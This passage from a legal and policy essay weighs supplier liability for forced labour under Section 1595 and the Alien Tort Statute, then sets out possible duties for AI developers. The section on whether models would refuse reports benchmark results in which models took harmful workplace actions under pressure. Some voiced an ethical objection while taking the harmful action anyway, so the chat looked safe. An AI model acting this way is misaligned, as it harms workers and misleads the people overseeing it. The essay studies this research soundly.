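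"Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove than actual knowledge. State attorneys general had publicly called Backpage a hub of trafficking in 2010, three years before its first contract with Salesforce. The *San Francisco Chronicle*, Salesforce's hometown newspaper, published at least 400 prominent articles about the site between 2009 and 2017. But general suspicion of an industry is not enough. The Seventh Circuit agreed with an earlier ruling on hotels that there is a gap between "should have known" and "might have been able to guess". A software vendor would not be on notice about a particular customer just because it had read about forced labour in clothing factories.

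Salesforce argued that it could be liable only if it also knew about G.G. in particular. The majority disagreed, because a company could then protect itself by never looking at individual victims. The majority compared this to a taxi firm that knowingly carries trafficking victims but stops its drivers from seeing who is in the back. Judge Thomas Kirsch dissented, reasoning that nobody can commit the crime against people in general, so the supplier must have had reason to know about the victim who is suing. He warned that the majority's reading could make nearly every company that did regular and personalised business with Backpage liable.

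This disagreement may matter less for workplace monitoring, because a vendor that stores its customers' records may already have the plaintiff's name, quota and fines on file.

Participation was the most contested element. The Seventh Circuit said a supplier can participate through a "continuous business relationship" in which it helps the venture succeed, even if it takes no part in the trafficking itself. The court said that selling standard products, such as bookkeeping software, telephones or pizza deliveries, is not enough. It distinguished Salesforce from a web host and from credit card companies, which had been indifferent to what their customers were doing. Benefit was the easiest element to satisfy, since Salesforce only had to know it was earning money from the contracts.

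Salesforce also relied on Section 230, a law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's content. That defence failed because the claim was about the company's own help to Backpage.

### The case since 2023

After the appeal, Salesforce called several allegations baseless and demanded that the plaintiffs withdraw them. The plaintiffs filed a new complaint in June 2025. Salesforce argued that this complaint omitted many of the allegations on which the Seventh Circuit had relied, but the trial judge, Virginia Kendall, considered only those that remained. On 7 January 2026 she allowed the Section 1595 claim to continue. She dismissed a second claim, which depended on Salesforce itself having broken the criminal law (Wood, 2026, *Ill. Judge Trims Revived Salesforce Sex-Trafficking Suit*).

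Kendall also explained that answering a customer's question about a feature does not amount to participation, but regularly configuring and tailoring the software to the customer's needs can. The legal scholar Eric Goldman criticises the decision because many vendors provide this sort of help as standard. In *Salesforce Still Can't Avoid Tertiary Liability FOSTA Claims* (2026), he points out that vendors would have to judge whether a customer's business is legal, with little information and sometimes before the courts have decided. During the years in question, courts had repeatedly held that Backpage was not liable for its users' advertisements. The Seventh Circuit itself had rebuked a sheriff for pressing Visa and Mastercard to stop serving the site.

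This objection is strong where the law is unclear, as it was for Backpage. It is weaker where an employer confiscates passports and adds fines to workers' debts, because the vendor's difficulty there is learning the facts, not interpreting the law. The vendor still might not know about the passports, and a rule that punishes close contact with customers gives it a reason not to ask.

Six more suits against Salesforce joined G.G.'s in August 2025. So far, these cases test whether a cloud software company can be liable for sex trafficking. How courts would treat a company that gave the same support to an abusive employer can only be inferred.

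### Why buying cobalt was different

Nearly two-thirds of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries, comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Former child miners and the representatives of miners who had been hurt or killed sued Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla under Section 1595. Some plaintiffs said that "sponsors" had advanced them food and money and then deducted the cost from their earnings. Others said they would have been blacklisted from every mine in the region if they stopped working. The companies bought cobalt through large suppliers, and the plaintiffs linked those suppliers' subsidiaries to the mines.

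In *Doe 1 v. Apple Inc* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that the plaintiffs had standing to seek damages but had not stated a valid claim. It reasoned that participating in a venture means sharing in an enterprise that involves risk and potential gain. The technology companies only bought from their suppliers and did not own any part of them or share their profits or risks.

The plaintiffs argued that the companies had the power to change conditions at the mines. Apple had paid for an audit of one supplier, and some of the companies had funded a model mine. The court thought these efforts showed encouragement, not control. It also gave little weight to the claim that the members of the venture controlled 80 to 85% of the Congolese cobalt supply chain, because this figure included the suppliers themselves. The plaintiffs had not shown how much the five companies bought.

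Salesforce had advised the wrongdoer and adapted its product to help that company grow, while Apple and the other cobalt buyers had only bought a commodity. This difference in involvement is what separates the cases, rather than who paid whom. A clothing brand that configured its supplier's quota software and reviewed the fines every week would be much more like Salesforce than Apple, even though it would be a buyer.

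Terry Collingsworth, the miners' lawyer, said the ruling gave companies "a strong incentive to avoid any transparency with their suppliers", according to The Fiji Times' *US court sides with Apple, Tesla, other tech companies over child labor*. He is partly right, because a company that never investigates is less likely to know about abuse. But the court also refused to treat audits as evidence of a shared venture, which removes one reason to avoid them.

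Plaintiffs face other problems when a defendant is far removed from the abuse. In 2022 a judge dismissed a similar suit over cocoa because the former child workers had not connected the companies to any specific plantation (D.C. Circuit, 2025). A monitoring vendor would be easier to link to a particular site. The D.C. Circuit also refused to let the miners seek a court order to end the forced labour, partly because other buyers might have kept the mines in business. An order against a vendor that can switch off its own software could have a more direct effect, but it is not settled whether private plaintiffs can obtain such orders under Section 1595.

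The D.C. Circuit also did not need to decide whether Section 1595 applies to abuse abroad. The trial judge had held that it does not. Any claim over a scam compound or a foreign factory would have to address this question.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The plaintiffs against Cisco practise Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese Communist Party outlawed in 1999, or are relatives of people who did. They allege that from 2001 Cisco won contracts to design parts of the Golden Shield, a national internet surveillance system, and that its marketing in China promised to adapt the system to the campaign against Falun Gong. They say Cisco's engineers in California built tools that identified believers by patterns in their internet activity, then supported and upgraded the system for years. They also allege that the company later added video surveillance, which the authorities combined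 with face recognition. According to the plaintiffs, the police used the system to identify people whom officials then detained and tortured. Their claim lists seven abuses, including forced labour.

They sued in 2011 under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. The statute does not list the violations. In 2004 the Supreme Court left courts a narrow power to recognise new ones. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed them to proceed with their claim that Cisco had aided and abetted the abuses.

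On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that only Congress can create new rights to sue over violations of international law, partly because such cases affect foreign policy. If courts cannot create a right to sue over the violation itself, they cannot hold a supplier liable for aiding it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that Congress and successive administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, so a suit against an American company would hardly change relations with China.

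One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Eight justices agreed that the act does not cover aiding and abetting, because it applies to a person who "subjects" someone to torture. A person who orders torture can still be liable.

The ruling leaves workers very little of the Alien Tort Statute. The court kept its earlier assumption that people can sue over three eighteenth-century offences (piracy, attacks on ambassadors' rights and violations of safe conduct), but none of them helps a victim of forced labour. The reasoning also applies to companies that commit abuses themselves. CACI (2026), an American military contractor that former prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq have sued, argued in a July brief that the ruling bars the direct claims against it. This is one party's argument, but it follows closely from Barrett's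 opinion.

The practical loss is harder to judge, because these suits were rare and usually failed. Sotomayor cites a study that counted 300 cases up to 2022, of which 52 succeeded. Others ended in large settlements, so the threat of a suit probably influenced companies more than one would expect from the number of judgments.

The justices did not decide whether Cisco had helped the Chinese police, whether that would have been wrong, or whether a supplier must intend the abuse or only know about it. In its 9 January order in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case but excluded that last question.

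This reasoning should not bar claims under Section 1595, because Congress expressly gave victims the right to sue participants. The Cisco plaintiffs could not easily have used that right, since Congress added it years after Cisco won its first contracts. Someone sent to forced labour in Xinjiang because of a newer surveillance system would not have that problem, but would still have to show that the law applies abroad.

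### Three hypothetical suppliers

Four factors recur in these cases: customisation, continuing support, knowledge and benefit. The allegations against Cisco were strong on all four, but the plaintiffs lost because no statute let them sue. The factors therefore matter only when a law such as Section 1595 applies. How they apply to AI and monitoring software is a matter of interpretation, because the law is not settled.

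Suppose a packing plant in the United States holds the passports of 300 migrants. It adds $5 to a worker's recruitment debt for each hour below quota, and the workers can prove that this is forced labour. Three suppliers serve the plant:

| Supplier | What it provides | What it knows | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer with an anonymous customer | Standard API access, which the plant uses to summarise output records | An email address and a payment card | $200 a month |
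| Software vendor | Sets up the quotas and fines, and adjusts them every month | The manager has explained the debts, and a newspaper has reported the passports | $5,000 a month |
| AI developer that has received a warning | Standard API access | A labour group has sent it the plant's account details and workers' statements | $200 a month |

The first developer would probably not be liable. It knowingly benefits from the customer's payments, but it has no reason to suspect this customer and has done nothing special for it. The workers' best argument would be that API access continues month after month, whereas the Seventh Circuit was sure only that a single sale of a standard product fell outside the law. They could also point to the content of the requests. If the plant regularly asks the model to add fines to debts, the developer's records contain evidence of abuse, and a court would have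 to decide whether the company "should have known" about requests that nobody on its staff had read.

A developer whose model reaches the plant through another company's product, as models do through CloudSeven, would have a further defence, that it did not deal directly with the plant. In an Eleventh Circuit case, hotel franchisors escaped liability for trafficking at hotels that other companies ran. The Seventh Circuit distinguished that case partly because Salesforce had dealt directly with Backpage.

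The vendor faces the greatest risk of liability. It adapts the tool that enforces the debt, adjusts it every month and knows why the workers cannot leave. Its position is worse than Salesforce's in one respect, because Salesforce's software helped Backpage find customers, while this vendor's software directly adds to the pressure on the victims. The D.C. Circuit would look for a shared enterprise, and the vendor's pricing could create one. If each worker misses quota for two hours a day over 25 days, the plant adds $75,000 a month to the workers' debts. A vendor that took 10% of the fines the plant collected would share in the proceeds of the coercion.

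The developer that ignores a warning is the hardest case. Once it has read the workers' statements, it can no longer deny knowledge. But the law also requires participation, and the developer may argue that it only failed to act. The Seventh Circuit accepted that Section 1595 requires more than "mere passive nonfeasance", a phrase from a 2023 Supreme Court case about terrorists' use of social media. The workers could cite a case against motel operators who kept taking a trafficker's money after his abuse of a young woman had become obvious. The comparison is imperfect because those operators had worked with him before and controlled the building.

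A court could reasonably dismiss the claim if the service stayed completely standard. Dismissal would be less likely if an engineer had helped the plant fix its connection after the warning, because the developer would have given specific help to a customer it knew to be abusive. OpenAI closed the accounts it linked to a scam network near Poipet after reading about debts and fines there. A developer that read the same material and kept the customer would take a serious legal risk for $2,400 a year.

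### Courts outside the United States

Other countries' courts may be more open to some of these claims. In 2020 Canada's Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Eritreans who said they had been forced to work at a mine partly owned by Nevsun, a Canadian company, could proceed with claims based on international bans on forced labour and slavery. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether Nevsun was liable. In December 2024 the English Court of Appeal allowed migrants who had made Dyson parts in Malaysia to bring their forced labour claims in England. Both suits concern companies that profited from the work, so these companies' position is closer to Apple's than to a software vendor's.

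French criminal law is more relevant to technology suppliers. In 2021 France's highest criminal court considered payments to armed groups by the Syrian subsidiary of the cement company Lafarge. It held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need not share the perpetrators' aims if the accomplice knows about the crimes and helps make them easier to commit. The same year, French investigating judges placed executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies under formal investigation, which is not a finding of guilt, for complicity in torture over sales of surveillance systems to Libya and Egypt.

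The French standard could suit a case like the one against Cisco, where the plaintiffs allege that the company knew what the police would do. It would help the packing plant's workers less, because forced labour by one employer is not normally a crime against humanity.

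## What AI developers could be required to do

The law so far requires little of AI developers when a customer coerces its workers. Import bans apply to goods, due diligence laws barely cover what customers do, and American courts consider how closely a supplier helped a particular abuser. Developers have their own rules, which customers must follow to use their models. Researchers, unions and lawmakers have also suggested or enacted duties that governments could extend to developers, though several began as rules for other companies or other harms.

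### What the usage policies prohibit

Of four large developers, Anthropic has the most detailed rules on employment. Its *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from facilitating human trafficking, and from tracking people's location, movements or communications without their consent. If a customer uses a model to set shifts, hours or pay, or to evaluate or discipline a worker, a qualified person must first review the result and be able to change it. The customer must also tell the worker that AI was involved. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* described such safeguards as requirements for consumer-facing uses. The new wording applies to anyone who uses the models for these decisions, including an employer that ranks its own staff.

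OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) are shorter. Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers, last revised in April 2025, is the only one of the four to mention forced labour.

| Developer | Trafficking and forced labour | Monitoring people | Inferring emotions | Decisions about workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
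| Anthropic | Bans facilitating trafficking | Bans tracking without consent | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Qualified reviewer, and notice to the worker |
| OpenAI | Names neither, but bans illicit activities | Bans monitoring private information without authorisation | Banned at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Human review of high-stakes actions |
| Google | Names neither, but bans illegal activities | Bans tracking without consent | No specific rule | Human supervision of harmful automated decisions |
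| Microsoft | Bans both | Bans ongoing surveillance without valid consent | Bans inference from physical or behavioural traits, such as facial expressions or speech patterns | Human oversight of decisions that may affect job opportunities |

Leaving forced labour out of a policy may matter less than it seems. When OpenAI closed the accounts of the scam network near Poipet, it listed trafficking and forced labour among the violations it detects and disrupts.

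Relying on consent is a bigger weakness. A worker whose employer holds her passport will sign whatever form the employer gives her, and none of the four companies explains whether a clause in a job contract counts as consent. Microsoft's requirement that consent be "valid" at least gives it grounds to reject such a form. EU regulators doubt that even ordinary employees are free to refuse.

OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* reminds customers that the act bans inferring emotions at work. OpenAI's own policy is stricter than the act because it is not limited to biometric data and also covers emotions inferred from typed messages.

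Anthropic's reviewer requirement does not cover internal summaries that are not themselves the recommendation, or fixed rules where the model makes no judgment about the individual. In the clothing factory described earlier, a fixed rule added the fines and a language model wrote the daily report. A vendor could argue that the factory needs no reviewer because the model never decided anything. If the report picks out slow workers, Anthropic could reply that the model is evaluating them.

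Nobody outside these companies can tell how often they enforce the rules on workers' behalf. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, but that total covers every kind of violation.

### Would the models refuse?

A model that refused to help coerce workers would offer some protection even if the developer never reviewed the account. No published test seems to focus on forced labour, but some recent studies come close.

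*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 models would carry out clearly unethical workplace requests, such as leaking an employee's medical records. The models could act on the requests using 21 ordinary tools, including one for processing job candidates. The researchers ran 108 scenarios in five languages, with and without pressure such as a claim that a superior had approved the request. The models took the harmful action in 2.76% of trials when they were told to refuse harmful requests, and in 13.64% without those instructions.

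In 8.57% of the cases where a model made a substantive tool call, it refused or raised an ethical objection but took the harmful action anyway. In one case, the model Qwen3-14B tried to arrange a bribe while pointing out that bribery is illegal. A manager who read only the chat would think the safeguard had worked.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, acted harmfully in 1.23% of English trials and 40.22% of Hindi ones, even with the ethical instructions. A language model had translated the scenarios and nobody systematically checked the Hindi, so the translation may explain part of the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no substantive tool calls on the harmful requests. Gemini completed all 110 legitimate tasks that the researchers set as a comparison, so its result wasn't due to an inability to use the tools.

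Models also complied less with hiring law under pressure. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) asked 18 models to choose interview questions from a bank of 200, some of which American law forbids. The models mostly avoided the unlawful questions at first but chose far more of them under pressure. Telling them to obey the law helped but did not solve the problem.

In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 1,124 questions about human rights. When asked to simulate a system that assigns work to the most productive people first, all four described rankings and automatic assignment without mentioning free choice, dignity or equal pay. The researchers counted such answers as failures. That is a demanding standard, since many lawful employers rank staff. Two of the researchers also both wrote the questions and graded the answers. The team warns that the questions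 were a stress test, so the failure rates do not describe ordinary use.

None of these studies covers the requests that a coercive employer would probably make. "Add 20 dollars to the balance of worker 412" is a clerical instruction, and a model would have no reason to refuse it without context showing what the balance is for. A better test would spread the evidence of coercion over a long session, with a debt in one file, a confiscated passport in another and a resignation letter in a third. Researchers could adapt the design of *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), which uses 1,152 scenarios that vary the right at stake, the actor, the people affected and the severity of the harm.

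### Checking who the customer is

C4ADS, the nonprofit that examined the scam compounds' software, recommends that AI developers verify customers' identities before giving them API access. A developer might ask for a company registration, a responsible person's name and a description of the product.

OpenAI used to do part of this. It required developers to get its approval for their applications until October 2022 and to register them until November 2022, after which it relied on monitoring for violations. Since November 2026, companies have again needed approval to give others direct access to its models, but not to build a model into a product. CloudSeven, the monitoring product that C4ADS examined, would be hard to classify. Its customers can choose a particular model and version, which looks like reselling access, but its reports on employees look like an ordinary product feature.

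Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees, shows what a vendor can do to limit misuse. Kohen's *Protecting Our Platform* (2026) explains that criminals disguised a trial version of the company's installer as an update to Zoom or Google Meet. Teramind closed the accounts involved and stopped issuing trials automatically. It also tightened its identity checks, limited trials to five monitored devices and blocked connections through services that hide a user's location. Customers must now pass a longer check before installing the software in hidden mode, where the person at the computer cannot see it.

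Teramind made these changes within weeks, which weakens the argument that checks are impractical for a vendor with more than 10,000 customers. But it designed them to stop fraud by strangers, so a real factory with a real director would pass and could then secretly watch its workers. The new installer also asks the user to confirm that the installation is authorised, but a trafficked worker would confirm it.

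Front companies also make it harder to check who a customer is. HiSeven, the business behind CloudSeven, was registered in Singapore and had signed a partnership memorandum with Alibaba Cloud, so a check of company records might have found nothing wrong. KT, the translation product that the compounds used, would have failed the same check because its claimed owner does not appear in Singapore's register. Even when a front company passes, the check gives investigators a name to follow and makes it harder for a banned customer to return the next day.

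Small developers would bear most of the cost if every customer had to answer the same questions. A developer could use the longer form only for products that monitor or penalise workers, and ask how many people the product covers, whether it can deduct pay, and whether the workers live on the employer's premises.

### Acting on signs of forced labour

C4ADS wants the police to have formal criteria for judging whether a software vendor is knowingly helping scam operations. It also suggests that investigators require a record of which models and cloud services a suspect product contains. These proposals target vendors and the fraud they assist. A duty for AI developers would go further and require them to look for signs of forced labour in their customers' accounts and respond.

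Some of the tools for detecting this misuse already exist. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists that search for violations, along with human reviewers. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which deals mainly with violence, reviewers look at the surrounding conversation because automated systems can miss a user's intent. In the Poipet case, OpenAI recognised possible signs of trafficking in what users had typed.

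A developer would need to look for combinations of signs, because a deduction for a staff loan or a note about a visa is normal in payroll work. It is much more serious if a debt grows whenever someone misses a quota and the same account is used to discuss how to stop people leaving. The developer could then ask the customer for an explanation, restrict the account or close it, depending on how strong the evidence is and whether asking would put anyone in danger.

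Goldman's criticism of the Salesforce ruling applies here, because suppliers would have to judge their customers' conduct on partial information. The law could limit this burden by starting the duty when a developer has specific evidence, such as a reviewed flag or a credible report. This resembles the UN human rights office's advice on companies that learn of a continuing harm. The law would also have to require some basic searching, because otherwise developers would benefit from not looking.

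### Contract terms for vendors

A developer can require vendors that build on its models to pass rules on to employers. Microsoft already requires business customers to provide a channel for reporting abuse, respond to reports, and keep people in charge of systems that act on their own. Anthropic applies its policy to the end users of products built on its models, including those who buy access through a cloud provider.

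A stronger contract could forbid vendors to offer automatic fines and require them to keep evidence and to suspend an employer after a confirmed abuse. It could also set the instructions the vendor gives the model. In the Lumen-bench experiment, adding ethical instructions cut harmful actions by about four-fifths. A careless vendor could adopt such instructions at little cost, but a vendor that sells to criminals would leave them out.

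Enforcement would depend on the developer, because the workers did not sign the contract and usually could not sue over it. Developers have little commercial reason to audit a paying customer. Under the American rulings, close involvement with a customer can also count against a supplier, so a developer's lawyers may advise it to limit its involvement. Legislators could reduce that problem by stating that an honest audit does not make the developer a participant in any abuse it uncovers.

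### Limits on ranking and penalties

In February 2025 Y Combinator, an American investor in start-ups, promoted a demonstration video by Optifye, a company it had funded. Optifye sold cameras and AI software that timed workers on factory assembly lines. In the video, a factory boss sees a poor figure on a dashboard and calls a supervisor, who confronts a worker called "Number 17" about an efficiency score of 11.4%. The worker says he has had a rough day, and the supervisor responds by citing the worker's record for the month. Viewers were outraged, and Y Combinator removed the video from its social media accounts.

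The video was a sales pitch with actors, so it is not evidence that a factory treated anyone this way. It does show that the designers chose to begin Optifye's dashboard with the worker, although cameras that time an assembly line can also be used to report on the line itself. Suppose one of 20 stations takes 75 seconds per garment and the rest take 60. A report on the line would show garments piling up at that station, and a supervisor might find a worn needle, a difficult seam or a tired worker.

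The law could bar vendors' software from ranking named individuals in real time or connecting a score directly to pay. The EU already stops platforms from letting software close a worker's account, and unions have negotiated over monitoring in some workplaces. Extending such limits to every vendor would make software less useful for coercion, because employers would have to detect and punish each lapse by other means.

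Employers would object that they need individual figures to train people, pay bonuses and find out who is struggling. A rule against all individual data would make those tasks harder, and it would be easy to evade because employers could use the rota to work out who sat at the slow station. A more practical rule would allow the data but restrict what the software does with it, for example by blocking automatic deductions and deleting detailed timings after a week. An employer could still fine people by hand, but fining 800 workers every hour would take supervisors a great deal of time.

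### Notice, appeals and reports

C4ADS recommends standard systems for reporting misuse, but its recommendations do not include appeals or compensation for workers. Support for those comes mostly from unions, the ILO convention on platform work and the EU's platform rules. Developers could write similar rights into their terms. Of the four developers, only Anthropic so far specifically requires its customers to tell workers when AI contributed to a decision about them. OpenAI lets customers appeal a ban but does not require them to offer workers an appeal.

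A right of appeal would help most where software makes many mistakes and the worker can complain safely, as in an office or an ordinary warehouse. In a locked compound it would be useless, and it could be dangerous if the manager who imposed a fine also heard the appeal. Workers there need a way to contact someone outside.

Several companies already accept reports from outsiders. Teramind has a page for reporting misuse, OpenAI responds to outside notices, and Microsoft has a reporting portal. Microsoft asks people to include service information from the API call if they can, but a warehouse worker would not see that information. Anthropic's notice rule has a related flaw, because customers don't have to reveal which company's model they used. A worker can therefore learn that AI helped cut her shifts without knowing which developer to contact.

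Requiring the notice to name the vendor and the developer would solve that. Workers could also report through a union or a trafficking helpline, which would protect their identity and filter out some false claims. Competitors and angry customers would send false reports too, so a developer should not cut off an employer because of one report. The channel would have to accept reports in workers' own languages. Managers in the compounds often hold workers' phones, so relatives and people who have escaped would also need to be able to use it.

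### Remedy

Closing a customer's account does not cancel a worker's existing debt. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a vendor that built the fining tool should help repay the fines, while a developer whose model only summarised the tool's output would usually owe less, or nothing.

Developers may find it harder to provide evidence than money. A worker suing an employer would want records showing the quota, the fine and the date. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company keeps API prompts and answers for 55 days to detect violations. Google also promises to use them only to enforce its policies. The first phase of an EU forced labour investigation can take about 84 days, so these records could be gone before the main investigation begins. Developers could be required to preserve records once they close an account for suspected forced labour, with an independent body controlling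 access so that the employer cannot use them against workers.

### Ordinary monitoring looks much the same

All the duties that depend on detection share a problem, because detection misses some cases and wrongly flags others. Raad and colleagues also tested whether models could identify answers that the study's experts had marked as failures. In its best setting, ChatGPT caught 969 of 1,098 failures, or 88%, and wrongly flagged 215 of 2,258 acceptable answers, or 9.5%.

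Suppose a developer has 100,000 business customers, of whom 100 hold workers in forced labour. A screen with the same error rates would catch 88 of those and also flag about 9,500 innocent firms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. A second check with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would leave nearly 1,000 firms flagged, 78 of them genuine cases. A purpose-built screen might do better or worse, since judging an answer is a different task from judging a customer.

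Coercion is hard to detect partly because the data sent to a model may not show it. A strict but lawful call centre and one whose agents owe money to a recruiter may send identical conversations for grading, because the debts are recorded in someone else's accounts. Searching only for rare signs, such as ransom demands or blocked escapes, would avoid flagging most innocent firms but miss employers who put nothing incriminating in writing.

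### The privacy cost of looking

To find coercion in customers' accounts, a developer has to read more of what customers send. This would also expose workers, because a monitoring product may send their messages and screenshots to the model. A worker who has secretly asked a chatbot how to get home might not want the developer's staff to read the question. Google lets authorised employees read flagged prompts, and some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, have good reasons to object.

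Developers could check less revealing data before reading users' messages. C4ADS suggests that makers of translation software track the volume and origin of requests. This would still draw attention to innocent users, such as an aid group translating for refugees on the Thai border. A developer could read the messages only when an unusual volume or origin coincides with a report or another strong sign of abuse. Microsoft approves some customers for modified abuse monitoring, so any duty to search would also need to specify whether such arrangements can cover workforce products.

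### Switching to another model

The vendor of a coercive product can switch to another AI supplier, and CloudSeven's code makes this easy. Developers can share information about banned accounts, as OpenAI did after the Poipet case, but this works only if other developers act on the information.

Some of the model families that CloudSeven can access, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, are open-weight, so a vendor can run them on its own machines, outside the developer's control. Some are also much more likely to carry out harmful requests. Qwen3-14B made substantive tool calls in 47% of its Lumen-bench trials (3,036 of 6,480). Across all the models, about 95% of such calls were harmful.

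This limits what a duty on developers can achieve, though a ban can still deny a vendor the model that works best in its customers' languages. Governments could also place duties on companies that vendors use whichever model they choose, such as cloud hosts and online marketplaces. Alibaba Cloud's marketplace listed both of the monitoring products that C4ADS examined, and the company could have asked questions about them first.

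### When reports endanger workers

In a scam compound, the account that sends the fraudulent messages may belong to a trafficked worker. A developer that gives the police the account's history also gives them evidence against the worker, not just the operators. Some of the Poipet users discussed the criminal liability of people whom traffickers had forced to take part. Authorities often fail to recognise victims, as they did in Laos, so the worker could be prosecuted.

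The ILO's 2014 protocol on forced labour requires the countries that ratify it to let their authorities refrain from punishing victims for crimes they were forced to commit. A developer cannot make prosecutors use that power, but it can separate the accounts used to assign desks and record fines from those used only to chat with scam targets, tell the police that people using the chat-only accounts may be victims, and involve an anti-trafficking organisation.

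Banning an account can endanger workers, since a manager who loses access may blame the person who last used it or guess who complained. A developer that suspects workers are being held captive could consult a specialist before acting and avoid giving the customer a reason that identifies anyone. Delay also has risks, because the people running the compound keep the tool, so somebody has to weigh both risks, preferably a specialist who can contact the workers.

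### Dividing the duties

Developers generally want customers to carry most of the responsibility. Anthropic makes the qualified reviewer responsible for the decision, and Microsoft makes customers answer for the applications they build. Deployers do control the threats, debts and passports used to coerce workers, so they should bear the main duty to stop the coercion. But a criminal group will ignore that duty, and a worker may be unable to enforce it.

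The EU's AI Act will give most of the design, testing and documentation duties to the company that sells a workplace system. This suits the Optifye case, where the vendor chose what the dashboard would show. It works less well for CloudSeven, whose makers used an obscure company structure and have since shut down.

C4ADS gives the developer a larger role through identity checks meant to keep out anonymous and malicious customers. Goldman's objection supports a smaller role for the developer, since the supplier furthest from the workplace knows least about it. The UN Guiding Principles base each company's responsibility on what it has done and can influence, rather than choosing one company.

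On the evidence from these cases, a division by knowledge and control makes more sense than making one company answer for everything:

| Company | Duties it is well placed to carry out |
|---|---|
| AI developer | Verify vendors of workforce products, test models on coercive requests, investigate specific reports, preserve evidence |
| Software vendor | Leave out automatic fines, check customers, record who changes quotas, switch off an abusive site |
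| Deployer | Free workers to leave, cancel unlawful debts, explain and review decisions, repay losses |

A company that holds two of these roles would have both sets of duties. When a vendor runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer can't investigate, so the vendor and its cloud host would have to. When a criminal group downloads the model and writes its own software, the people holding the workers fill all three roles, and the police would have to enforce the duties.
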